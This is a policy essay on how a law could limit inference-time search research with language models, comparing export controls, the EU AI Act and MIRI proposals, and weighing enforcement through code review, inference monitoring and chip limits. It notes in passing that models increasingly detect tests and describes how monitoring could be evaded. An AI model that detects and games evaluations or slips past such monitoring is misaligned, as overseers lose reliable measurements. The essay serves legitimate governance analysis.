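The notice imposed no controls, and officials don't appear to have put planning, game playing or reinforcement learning on the control list as whole fields since then. They published rules on specific technologies instead. In May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security used a proposed rule on marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022), to announce that it would stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" because this had sometimes delayed controls. Officials had found that a technology can be a finished product at one company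 while another is still developing it. Tree search would have been just as hard to sort, because it was long established in Go but new to language models.

### A control with four conditions

The bureau took a much narrower approach in January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created an entry on the control list called ECCN 0D521. It required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, but only for software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network (a type of network often used on images) to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of points that map a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

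1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. Adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network on both kinds of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

A program that trains a network to find tumours in X-rays is outside this entry because an X-ray isn't geospatial imagery. A program that learns to count trees in satellite photographs is also outside it if the user has to type commands instead of using a graphical interface. Papers on neural networks, and the general software libraries for training them, were never close to meeting all the conditions.

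The words "specially designed" narrowed the entry further. Paul Hastings, a law firm, explained that the entry covers software capable of this kind of training only if someone developed it for that purpose. But WSGR, another law firm, advised that splitting a product into separate programs would probably not avoid the control if the programs met all the conditions when working together.

Such a specific definition is easy to design around. A developer could remove the graphical interface and export a program that finds missile launchers just as well. That may not have worried officials much. They can describe an item in the table of temporary controls by its model number, so they may have had a particular product in mind.

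It is unclear whether the complaints about the 2018 list led to this narrower drafting. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a law firm's analysis from the day of the rule, says the rule did not come from the review of emerging technologies. But the bureau later described the software as an emerging technology and the control as consistent with the same law.

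The control was temporary and seems to have lapsed. Entries of this type last one year, and officials can extend them twice while they seek agreement from other countries. The United States took its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau therefore extended the control to 6 January 2023. A further extension would have required a senior official's finding and a published notice.

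The Bureau of Industry and Security's official table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gave that expiry date in its January 2025 version, with no amendment after January 2022. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, is the same. On expiry, the software would have become "EAR99", a category for items subject to the regulations but not on the control list, and most exports of those need no licence. The table still includes the entry, but that doesn't show the control is still in force, because it also includes one for an epoxy whose date passed in 2016. The lapse is an inference from the dates, since officials don't seem to have announced the end of the control and could have moved the software to another entry.

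### Intrusion software and the people who fix it

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had a worse experience with a control they adopted in December 2013. They were worried about companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

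The members controlled the systems and software that people use to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Someone who carried an infected phone across a border would therefore not be exporting a controlled item.

The control on technology caused the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Boston discovers that a malformed picture can take over a phone. To prove it, she writes an exploit, a short program that gets past the phone's protections and runs her instructions. The exploit meets the definition of intrusion software. If she then explains how it works to the manufacturer's engineers in Seoul so they can fix the flaw, she may be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The Wassenaar lists exempt technology in the public domain, so she could avoid the problem by publishing the exploit, but then criminals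 could read it too.

The US government proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. The Center for Democracy & Technology recalls that security specialists were surprised to find controls on tools that both attackers and defenders use. That year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Japan where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws in phones, because the export rules were difficult to comply with.

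US officials renegotiated with the other members, and in December 2017 the group agreed on exemptions. The controls on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) or to "cyber incident response" (sharing information needed to deal with an attack). The members also narrowed the wording on software that operates intrusion tools and excluded software that only provides updates, but they kept the basic definition of intrusion software. The United States put its version into force only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

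The drafters had defined the software by what it does, and an exploit does the same thing whoever writes it, so their fix had to depend on who receives the information and why. This works fairly well for security flaws because manufacturers and emergency response teams are easy to identify. An exemption for safety research on process reward models would be harder to write because the same research also improves capability.

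### The minimax program that is not AI

The European Union dealt with search algorithms more directly than any of the export rules did. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI as software developed with techniques from an annexed list. The list included machine learning, expert systems, and "search and optimization methods". A route planner running A* could have counted as AI under that definition.

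Legislators dropped the list before passing the Act in 2024. The final definition depends mainly on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That wording was still broad, since a chess program in some sense infers a move from a position. The Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* of February 2025.

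The guidelines exclude systems based on "classical heuristics" from the definition, describing them as systems that apply predefined rules or algorithms to find approximate solutions rather than learning from data. Their example is a chess program that uses minimax, the look-ahead method Shannon proposed, with a heuristic formula to evaluate positions.

If a programmer replaces the formula with a neural network trained on millions of positions, the reason for the exclusion no longer applies, even though the search is the same. Stockfish's developers made this change in 2020, so its older versions fit the Commission's example closely, but recent ones probably don't. A search that uses a language model to propose candidates would count as an AI system because the model learned from data, whether or not the search procedure would count on its own.

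The boundary is less clear for other programs. The guidelines also include AI systems that reason from rules and facts supplied by human experts, and they list searching among the operations such systems perform. One could therefore argue either way about whether a theorem prover with no learned parts is an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

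Researchers also have a protection that doesn't depend on the definition. Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. An engineer at a company could spend a year improving tree search for a language model without the Act applying to that work. The company's duties would begin when it offered the result to customers.

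### Which devices kept general research out?

The rules relied on different features to separate what they covered from everything else:

| Rule | What it covered at its widest | What spared general research |
|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | Most encryption source code in electronic form | Permission to post public code after notifying the government |
| US notice, 2018 | Whole fields of AI, as candidates only | Officials chose specific technologies instead |
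| ECCN 0D521, 2020 | One kind of image-training software | A stated purpose and four features that all had to be present |
| Wassenaar controls, 2013 | Tools and knowledge for intrusion software | Exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks |
| EU AI Act | In the first proposal, any listed technique, including search | A definition based on inference, with exemptions for research |

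Snuffle is the closest technical match to inference-time search. In both cases, a short, generic program turns a component into something a government may want to control. Officials left the hash function unrestricted and controlled the encryption program wrapped around it. This failed to contain encryption because so many people could write such a program. A limit on search methods would also restrict the wrapper, not the language model inside it. Anyone could download a hash function, but a language model is much harder to build than `search`, and at least the strongest models can stay on their owners' servers.

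ECCN 0D521 is the best model for how to write a rule. It controlled software that combined certain elements, so mathematicians and programmers could work freely on any one of them. But it described a product that someone could inspect, while a restriction on research has to apply before there is a product. An engineer testing a new branching rule on a puzzle, for example, may not know whether it will ever be useful for text. The control also lasted only about three years, and nobody seems to have published evidence on whether it kept anyone from getting the software, so it is stronger evidence that officials can write a narrow rule than that such a rule works.

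The intrusion-software controls are more like a limit on research, because they covered knowledge as well as products. They also show most clearly the risk of defining software by what it does. The 2013 definition covered a researcher's exploit, and "software that makes a language model more capable" would likewise cover a test suite, a better prompt and possibly a faster chip driver.

The EU's approach distinguishes a minimax chess program from a search that uses a language model by whether part of the system learned from data. Neither version of MIRI's article clearly makes this distinction. The test works for finished systems, but a paper on tree search contains no trained model, so the test would not cover the paper even if every reader planned to use tree search with a trained model.

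All of these rules also had an easier task than a halt would have. The export controls restricted sending software and knowledge to foreigners, and the AI Act regulates products and their use. Throughout the 1990s, an American could legally invent a new cipher at home and share it with other Americans. None of the five rules had to stop anyone from discovering a better algorithm, so their drafters could exempt research without giving up much that they wanted.

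## Can a rule reach the use with language models and leave general algorithms research alone?

A rule can come close to doing both if it applies only when someone combines a search method with a large general-purpose model. Such a rule leaves mathematicians, Go programmers and chemists alone, but it also lets them publish results that others can later apply to language models. Other designs either restrict far more than language models or depend on facts that officials can't know in time.

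MIRI's researchers have not settled this boundary. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, but treats the question of which research to ban as out of scope. Six simple rules show what the choice involves:

1. Named methods: nobody may study or use best-of-N sampling, process reward models, beam search or Monte Carlo tree search.
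2. Combination: nobody may test or run inference-time search with a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.
3. Purpose: nobody may do research in order to make general-purpose AI more capable.
4. Measured gain: nobody may develop a method that raises a general-purpose model's average score on a standard set of tests by more than five points over existing methods that use the same computation.
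5. Transfer: nobody may develop a method that still works well when someone copies it to another domain.
6. Approved methods: anyone may use the search methods on an official list, and using a new one requires a ruling from a regulator.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit comes from MIRI's draft, and the five points are only an illustration. The table applies the rules to eight cases, one of which has two stages.

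| Case | Named methods | Combination | Purpose | Measured gain | Transfer | Approved methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof about a new tree search rule, with no model in it | Restricted | Free | Free | Free | Restricted | Free |
| A new search rule tested on Go | Restricted | Free | Free | Free | Restricted | Review |
| The same rule, later tested on a large language model | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted | Review |
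| A process reward model for a small mathematics model | Restricted | Free | Unclear | Free | Unclear | Free |
| Synthesis planning with a chemistry model | Restricted | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| A better search over formal proofs | Restricted | Free | Unclear | Free | Unclear | Review |
| Best-of-N sampling in safety research on a large model | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Free | Restricted | Free |
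| A software firm that keeps whichever of 20 attempts passes its tests | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Free | Restricted | Free |
| A faster beam search in an open-source library | Restricted | Free | Unclear | Unclear | Restricted | Review |

No court has interpreted wording like this, so the entries are interpretations of the text, and some are debatable. Someone who wants to halt progress in general-purpose AI without affecting other fields would want a restriction in the third row and few or none in the others.

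### Naming the methods

The ban on named methods covers every use of those methods because the names describe general procedures. A chemist who plans a synthesis with Monte Carlo tree search runs essentially the same algorithm as a company that searches over a language model's answers.

The ban would still miss some searches with language models. For example, the ten-line `search` function that repaired a buggy program is a best-first search. When it runs for several rounds, it isn't best-of-N sampling, beam search or Monte Carlo tree search, and it uses a test suite instead of a process reward model, so it would stay legal. Adding best-first search to the list would cover it, but would also restrict A* and many theorem provers.

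Readers of *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post by a technology lawyer, discussed a similar difficulty with the US ban on assault weapons, which listed models, features and magazine capacities. One reader argued that the law did little to reduce gun violence because much of the list was about appearance and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. For AI, the reader wanted a long list of forbidden activities plus a ban on any other route to superintelligence. The lawyer replied that companies would give any text governments signed to their lawyers and tell them to find a way around it. A catch-all clause would also bring back the vagueness that a list is supposed to remove.

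### Judging research by its purpose

The purpose rule restricts the language-model test and leaves most of the other cases unrestricted. It is weak in the three cases where the purpose is unclear.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers rules of this kind in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024). He wants to stop research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems more capable in general than humanity. He says he knows almost nothing about policy, but points out that criminal law already depends on what people intend and believe. For example, a killing is murder only if the killer meant it and had no reasonable grounds to fear for their own life. A government could similarly make it a crime to conspire to write an AGI, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. He thinks such a law would slow the research even if people could evade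 it, because researchers generally want to publish and do work their society accepts.

A rule based on the purpose of research would probably be easy to apply to an engineer hired to improve a company's largest model, because the job description would show the purpose. It would be harder to apply to a volunteer who speeds up beam search in a library, because people use the library for speech recognition and translation as well as for chatbots, and the volunteer may not care which. If a company that builds general-purpose AI sponsored a search for formal proofs, the mathematicians and their employer could have different purposes. A student who trains a process reward model for school mathematics could describe the same experiment as work on a tutoring tool or as a step towards general reasoning, and researchers would soon learn to use the description that the rule allows.

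Another reason to avoid vague definitions, according to the lawyer's post, is that society can absorb a mistaken verdict in a murder trial but perhaps not a mistake about AGI. The lawyer also expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU AI Act, with fines instead of prison. The post compares the likely result to tax avoidance, where companies legally achieve most of what a law was meant to prevent.

This objection is stronger against a vague ban on superintelligence than against a vague limit on search research. If officials wrongly approved a paper on tree search, the likely result would be models scoring a few points higher on some tests. But many wrong approvals could add up, and the companies with the best lawyers would probably get most of them.

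### Why a measured gain comes too late

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* mainly argues that a law has to act before the harm. If a treaty bans "AI that could cause human extinction", nobody can prove a violation before the extinction happens, and afterwards no one is left to enforce the treaty. The post contrasts this with nuclear agreements, which use quantities that inspectors can check in advance, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

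A limit of five points on a test can't be checked in advance the way the plutonium limit can. An inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, but nobody can measure what a search method adds until someone has invented it and run it on a model, and by then the research is finished. The rule could still stop a company from selling the method, but the engineer and everyone who saw the experiment would already know how it works.

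The lawyer doesn't reject capability measurements altogether. The post suggests, for example, banning systems that can replicate on their own, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. Inspectors could test a finished system for these abilities before anyone released it. Such tests can therefore come in time to enforce a limit on deployment, but they come too late to enforce a limit on research.

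Officials could avoid the problem if they could predict the gain. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that, so they chose to count computation instead. Small trials don't remove the uncertainty. They cite practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, and research that found the benefit of several major innovations depends on the scale of training. A search method might add one point with a small model and ten with a large one, or the reverse.

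Small gains are hard to establish even afterwards. Suppose a model answers about half of 200 test questions correctly. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 5 points. A method that adds nothing would therefore appear to exceed the five-point limit about one time in six. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take about 5,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if both methods answer the same ones.

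Developers could also make a real gain look small. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, the adaptive branching method of Misaki and colleagues beat the alternatives only with more than 64 model calls. A company that tested it with 50 calls could truthfully report no gain. It could also split a nine-point improvement into three methods worth three points each.

Measurements can still be useful as a warning. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained gains in capability, but treats one as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, partly because models increasingly detect tests.

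### Benson-Tilsen's tests

Benson-Tilsen is also the reader who asked MIRI's team what category could capture most AGI research. He offered several tests with his question, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. The test most relevant to search would forbid running searches over "very algorithmically rich spaces", and would also forbid greatly enriching or speeding up existing searches.

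He didn't define the phrase, but a natural reading is that a space is algorithmically rich if it contains many different algorithms. A large space need not be rich in this sense. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but each is only an arrangement of stones. By contrast, the Python programs that fit on a few pages include sorting methods, simple chess engines and other search programs.

On this reading, the rule would not restrict Go or synthesis planning, because their searches cover moves and reactions. The firm that draws 20 programs would be searching a rich space, and so would almost anyone who searches over a language model's answers, since text can contain programs. But so would a compiler researcher who looks for the shortest machine code for a task without using any AI model, and so would Levin's universal search, which runs every possible program and is useless in practice.

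The test would also cover much of AI training, because the weights of a large network can encode many different algorithms. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run to include any "search/learning methods" that optimise an AI's parameters. Benson-Tilsen may have had training in mind, because he had earlier asked on his blog, tsvibt, whether a law could ban "unbounded algorithmic search".

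The part of the rule about speeding up existing searches is the hardest to confine to AI. A general improvement to beam search makes it faster in every search space, rich or not. The volunteer would therefore break the rule even if everyone who asked for the improvement worked on speech recognition.

### Why general search fails a transfer test

Benson-Tilsen also suggests a transfer test, which bans a system if other researchers can copy it into a different domain and it works well there. This is a reasonable way to recognise a general-purpose model. A language model can discuss both Go and chemistry, while AlphaGo's networks are useless for planning a chemical synthesis. But when officials apply the test to search methods, it does nearly the opposite of what they want, because it bans general algorithms that work in many domains and can allow methods that work only with language models.

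A programmer can move the `search` function from a number puzzle to a language model by changing two arguments, the proposer and the scorer. The same function would also work on molecules, or anything else a program can propose and score.

Proofs transfer in the same way. The bound on UCB1's losses applies to coding prompts as well as slot machines. A theorem that held only for Go would usually be a weaker result. The more general a piece of search research is, the more researchers in the field value it, and the more clearly it fails the transfer test.

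Some work on language models would pass. A set of prompts that gets one model to check its legal arguments more carefully might be useless with other models or in other fields, so it would pass even if it made that model more capable. The result also depends on how much of a system officials examine. The chemist's planner passes as a whole because its network covers only chemical reactions, but its tree search would fail if officials examined that part separately.

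A related proposal would require developers to show that their system fails when they remove its domain-specific knowledge, a test called a lesion experiment. The chemist could do this by removing the reaction data, but the inventor of a general search rule couldn't, because the rule contains no such knowledge.

Benson-Tilsen also suggests that researchers could declare a specific task, such as driving a car, and give task-specific reasons for expecting their work to succeed. The Go programmer could do both, but the mathematician's theorem may not be for any particular task. Researchers could also tailor their stated reasons, just as they could tailor their stated purposes. His last suggestion is to ban a system if a red team (testers who act as adversaries) can use it for certain tasks. A search program can do very little without a model, and its abilities with one depend heavily on which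 model it is, so the red team would mostly be testing whatever model it had connected.

### What the combination rule gets right and wrong

The combination rule works like ECCN 0D521, the US export control that covered image-analysis software only if it met several conditions at once. Because the rule applies only when a large general-purpose model is used, its definition of search can be very broad without affecting other fields. A developer couldn't avoid the rule by replacing tree search with the ten-line `search` function. The rule doesn't cover the proof, the Go program or the synthesis planner because none of them uses such a model.

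The student's mathematics model is also unrestricted. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. That margin would shrink if training methods kept improving. After just under seven years of improvement at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI uses, 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

The rule does not restrict the search over formal proofs as long as a specialised network suggests the steps. If the group used a large commercial language model instead, the rule would apply, even though the output would still be proofs in Lean. An exemption for searches that produce only formally checked proofs would be easy to write. It should exclude anyone who then trains a general-purpose model on those proofs, since the exempt search would then be producing training data.

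The rule also affects safety research. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a large model ever gives a certain harmful answer, and the true rate is one in a thousand. She needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She scores each attempt for harmfulness and looks at the worst, which is best-of-N sampling with harmfulness as the score. This doesn't make the model more useful, but it meets every condition of the rule. MIRI's draft lets its technical body make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, and a combination rule could include a similar exception for search. The exception should cover running a known search method but not inventing a better one, because a method that finds harmful answers in fewer attempts could also do the same for correct answers if someone changed the scorer.

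The software firm is the most difficult case. It wants working code and isn't doing research on search, but it runs a search with a large general-purpose model. A government might try to exempt small searches, but Land's system gained its 20 points on ARC-AGI-2 with at most 29 candidates per puzzle. A limit of 100 attempts would exempt both. A limit of 25 would exempt only the firm, but only by luck, because the firm might need 30 attempts next month. By Forethought's rule of thumb, using 20 times as much inference is worth about eight times as much training, so ordinary commercial use isn't trivial either.

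### Letting a regulator decide what is new

An approved-methods list would treat the firm better. Best-of-N sampling would be on the list from the first day, so the firm and the safety researcher could continue without asking anyone. On its own, though, the list would require the Go programmer, the proof-search group and the library volunteer to get permission for every new idea. If the list applied only to large general-purpose models, none of those three would need permission, and only the language-model test would need a ruling. The two rules therefore work better together. MIRI's list covers training runs, so governments would have to extend the idea to inference.

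Officials would still have to decide which methods are new. In some cases they could compare outputs and treat a faster beam search as the same method if it returns the same text as the old version for every input they try. MIRI's draft does something similar for training, where the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance. But if a beam search runs twice as fast, its user can double the beam width in the same time, so even an identical method can lead to better answers. Adaptive branching would be harder to classify. It searches a tree of programs, as some versions of Monte Carlo tree search do, but chooses branches by Thompson sampling instead of UCT. Officials could reasonably call it either a variant of a listed method or a new one.

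Researchers could ask a regulator whether a project is allowed before they start it. Scher proposes that organisations likely to do restricted research register their plans, mainly to prevent accidental violations and to make deliberate ones harder to excuse. American universities already review experiments on people in advance, and Scher expects that automated review of AI research could be much faster. But the regulator would face the same prediction problem as under the measured-gain rule. It could avoid this by refusing every new method, which would stop research on search with large models, though a government that wanted a complete halt might prefer that.

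A good list also needs a regulator that can resist pressure. Scher and colleagues compare this regulator to the US agency that decides day to day which nuclear weapons information is secret. Benson-Tilsen worries that a committee could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary, since many people would want fewer restrictions. The lawyer reports that people who worked on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI said each draft became weaker after feedback from the companies expected to sign it. A binding rule would probably attract more lobbying.

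### Lawful results that someone applies later

Even with a good list, the combination rule leaves a gap. Suppose a mathematician proves that a new way of choosing branches needs half as many evaluations. A Go programmer confirms the result, and a volunteer adds the method to an open-source library. None of them uses a large general-purpose model, so they all stay within the law. The only restricted step is the last and easiest one, applying the method to a language model, which an engineer could do in an afternoon. Snuffle created a similar problem for officials who controlled encryption but not hash functions.

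Important advances can begin in work on a specific application. The transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper that tested it mainly on machine translation. A combination rule would have allowed that work, and an exemption for specific applications probably would have too.

A government could accept the gap, since companies that obey the law still couldn't use the new method with their largest models without a ruling. The likely loss also looks small where the verifier is a trained model, because better verifiers have added more there than better search rules. The rule can cover verifier research without affecting route planners or chess engines. The loss could be larger on tasks with a test suite or a proof checker. Accepting the gap relies on officials being able to discover the engineer's experiment, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,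 calls verification of a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan.

The other answer is to widen the rule to any search research that could make language models more capable. One reader of the lawyer's post argued for starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a precise one could take too long. For search, a broad start would restrict work on airline schedules, chip verification and delivery routes until officials learned which results were harmless. They might never learn this, because a result that has no use with language models today could become useful when the models change. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. A rule on all search research would also cover many people who have never worked on AI.

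A government could also widen the rule only within AI, by removing the training threshold so that the rule covers general-purpose models of any size. Much research on search with language models uses small models, and the methods often carry over to larger ones. Under the original rule, an engineer can develop a better process reward model on a small general-purpose model and publish it for others to use with a large one. The wider rule would restrict that work but not the proof, the Go program or the synthesis planner. It would have to keep the words "general-purpose" to avoid covering the language models that chemists often train on molecules written as strings of text. It would also affect students and safety researchers who can afford only small models, including those who study process supervision. The student's mathematics model would be unrestricted if she trained it from scratch on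 mathematics, but perhaps not if she started from a small general-purpose model, as many researchers do.

This narrower extension is easier to justify than a limit on all search research. It covers the work on verifiers and reasoning steps that seems to matter most for language models, and most of the burden falls on AI research. It wouldn't stop researchers from lawfully discovering a general result as important as the transformer. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict mathematicians and programmers before anyone knew which of their results mattered, and the gains measured so far are too small to justify such a broad limit.

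## Could such a rule be enforced, or would limits on chips and models do the job instead?

Governments could probably enforce a rule on search research inside large AI companies, but not among everyone else who can run a model. The research takes a short program, a model and a modest number of chips. Inspectors can count chips and identify models much more easily than they can find a program. But a search changes neither the chips nor the model, so most limits on chips and models don't prevent it.

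### What would inspectors see of a search?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes a short program that sends a large model the same coding task fifty times, tests the answers and uses a new rule to decide which ones to revise. Of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists, these four bear most directly on the experiment:

| Mechanism | What inspectors examine | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of code | All code at organisations likely to do restricted research | The whole program, including the new rule |
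| Review before publication | Results that researchers want to publish | The rule, if the engineer submits a paper |
| Monitoring of inference | Prompts, outputs and use of tools | Fifty similar requests, but perhaps not the scoring |
| Chips that run only approved models | Which model is running | An approved model in normal use |

Inspectors can see the most through code review. Scher suggests that the reviewing AI could also read experiment logs and research documents, and pass on only its findings about compliance, so that the company's other secrets stay private. The inspectors would need proof that the review happens every time and that nobody has tricked the reviewer. Search code is also hard to identify, because a script that retries a task until the tests pass looks much like the engineer's experiment. Without a list of approved methods, the reviewer would have to flag a lot of ordinary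 software. The engineer could also memorise a ten-line program and retype it at home.

Review before publication has precedents in American law, such as the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. Scher would apply the review to organisations and researchers likely to do restricted research, which would probably not include a mathematician who works on slot-machine problems. Computer scientists often develop code in public repositories, so a method may be available long before anyone submits a paper about it. Scher notes that this practice would have to change for high-risk work.

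Monitoring inference would be good at catching someone who asks a model to invent a better tree search, but worse at catching someone who runs one. If the search program and the tests are on a customer's own computer, the model provider sees only fifty requests for a Python function, which a class of students with the same homework could also produce. Requests that include failed tests look more like a search, but ordinary coding assistants send them too. Scher expects that companies could easily add AI research to the uses their classifiers already look for. Proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers cover all of a company's inference is harder.

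Inspectors could look at a chip's power draw and memory use instead of reading prompts. These might distinguish training from inference, but generating fifty answers for one search takes the same kind of computation as generating one answer each for fifty customers.

A list of approved models wouldn't stop the engineer, whose model is on it, but it could block some verifiers. A new process reward model is a separate model, so chips that accept only approved models wouldn't run it. That matters because better verifiers have often improved results more than better search rules have. But the engineer could prompt the approved model to judge its own answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with Gemini, and the chip would still be running only an approved model. The closest precedent Scher gives for such chips is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

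Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These methods could work well against a secret training run, which needs a data centre and many staff, but a search experiment may involve only one person, with no colleague to report it.

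A law can still reduce research that it can't fully detect. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. A drop that large seems more plausible for companies with large models than for hobbyists and students, who have less to lose and are harder to find.

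### How many chips does the research need?

Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Most consumers don't own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

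Research on search can need even less compute because it doesn't require any training. Suppose the engineer tests a new rule on 500 problems, with 100 attempts of 4,000 tokens at each, using a model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, one attempt takes 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the whole experiment takes 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The engineer could test 35 versions of the rule before reaching 10²¹ FLOP.

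The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a format called FP8 that trades some precision for speed. If the chips achieve half of that in practice, the daily total is

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 1.37 × 10²¹ operations

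Dividing by 5.6 × 10¹⁴ gives about 2.4 million attempts a day.

The real number would be lower because memory speed limits how fast a model can generate tokens. The model's weights take up 70 gigabytes in FP8, and a chip has to read all of them to generate a token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second if it works on one answer at a time. At that rate, sixteen chips would complete only about 16,500 attempts a day. Batching, or working on several answers at once, raises the total, so best-of-N sampling can get much closer to the upper figure than a tree search, unless the tree search works on many problems at once.

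The engineer's 50,000 attempts would take half an hour at the maximum rate, or five hours at a tenth of it. Even if governments lowered the limit to one chip, the experiment would take only about three days at the slower rate. A limit on unmonitored chips can prevent large training runs on small clusters, but it does almost nothing to prevent research on search.

### What do training thresholds count?

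Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. The two state laws make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard, but they don't limit how fast models can improve.

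The laws differ in how they treat a search that produces training data. The preamble to the EU Act counts the computing power used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A company that draws many answers during reinforcement learning would have to count that computing power under SB 53. If it generated practice programs months earlier and saved them, it could argue that the search was not part of training.

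The difference hardly matters for a small project but can matter a lot for the largest models. The round of search and training described earlier took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the EU threshold. Ord puts the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about the Californian threshold even without pre-training. He also points out that the EU Act requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market. A laboratory could improve a model through its own searches and use it internally without outsiders knowing.

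None of the three thresholds counts the inference used to serve customers, so a model can stay below all three and still become more capable through search. Ord expects the first problems to come from people who use far more inference than normal, perhaps 100,000 times as much, on a few important tasks.

*The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model that falls below the EU's training-compute threshold. R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a third of the threshold, but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is weaker evidence about search than it seems, because R1 learned to reason at length through further training. OpenAI has also not published how much compute o1 took, and DeepSeek's training may simply have been efficient.

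One repair Ord considers is to keep the law's threshold for large models and add a lower one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that have had extra training to use a lot of inference. He warns that this would make the rule less clear-cut. The lower threshold would also miss an ordinary model run inside a separate search program, since best-of-N sampling needs no special training.

The other fix is to test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU can already classify a model by its capabilities, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to take inference into account, but California's law has no such option. The tests would have to include a search program, and someone might invent a better one a month later. A regulator would then have to retest every old model, including those that anyone can download. That risk is a reason to test with generous budgets,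 but the results still wouldn't show what a model could do with a search method that doesn't exist yet.

Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds. Large models benefit from search too, so the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training.

### Could a cap on inference fill the gap?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to block the development of artificial general intelligence, has proposed limits on the computation that AI systems use when they run as well as when they train. A cap on inference covers every search method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't need a definition of search. But its effect depends heavily on whether it applies to a whole system or to a single task.

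Suppose a company may use at most 10¹⁶ operations a second to run the 70-billion-parameter model. It could write about 18 answers a second, each 4,000 tokens long, across all its customers, which is far too few for a popular service. But someone with exclusive use of the system could generate 10,000 attempts at one hard question in less than ten minutes. A cap on the rate of computation would therefore make ordinary service unworkable long before it prevented an intensive search.

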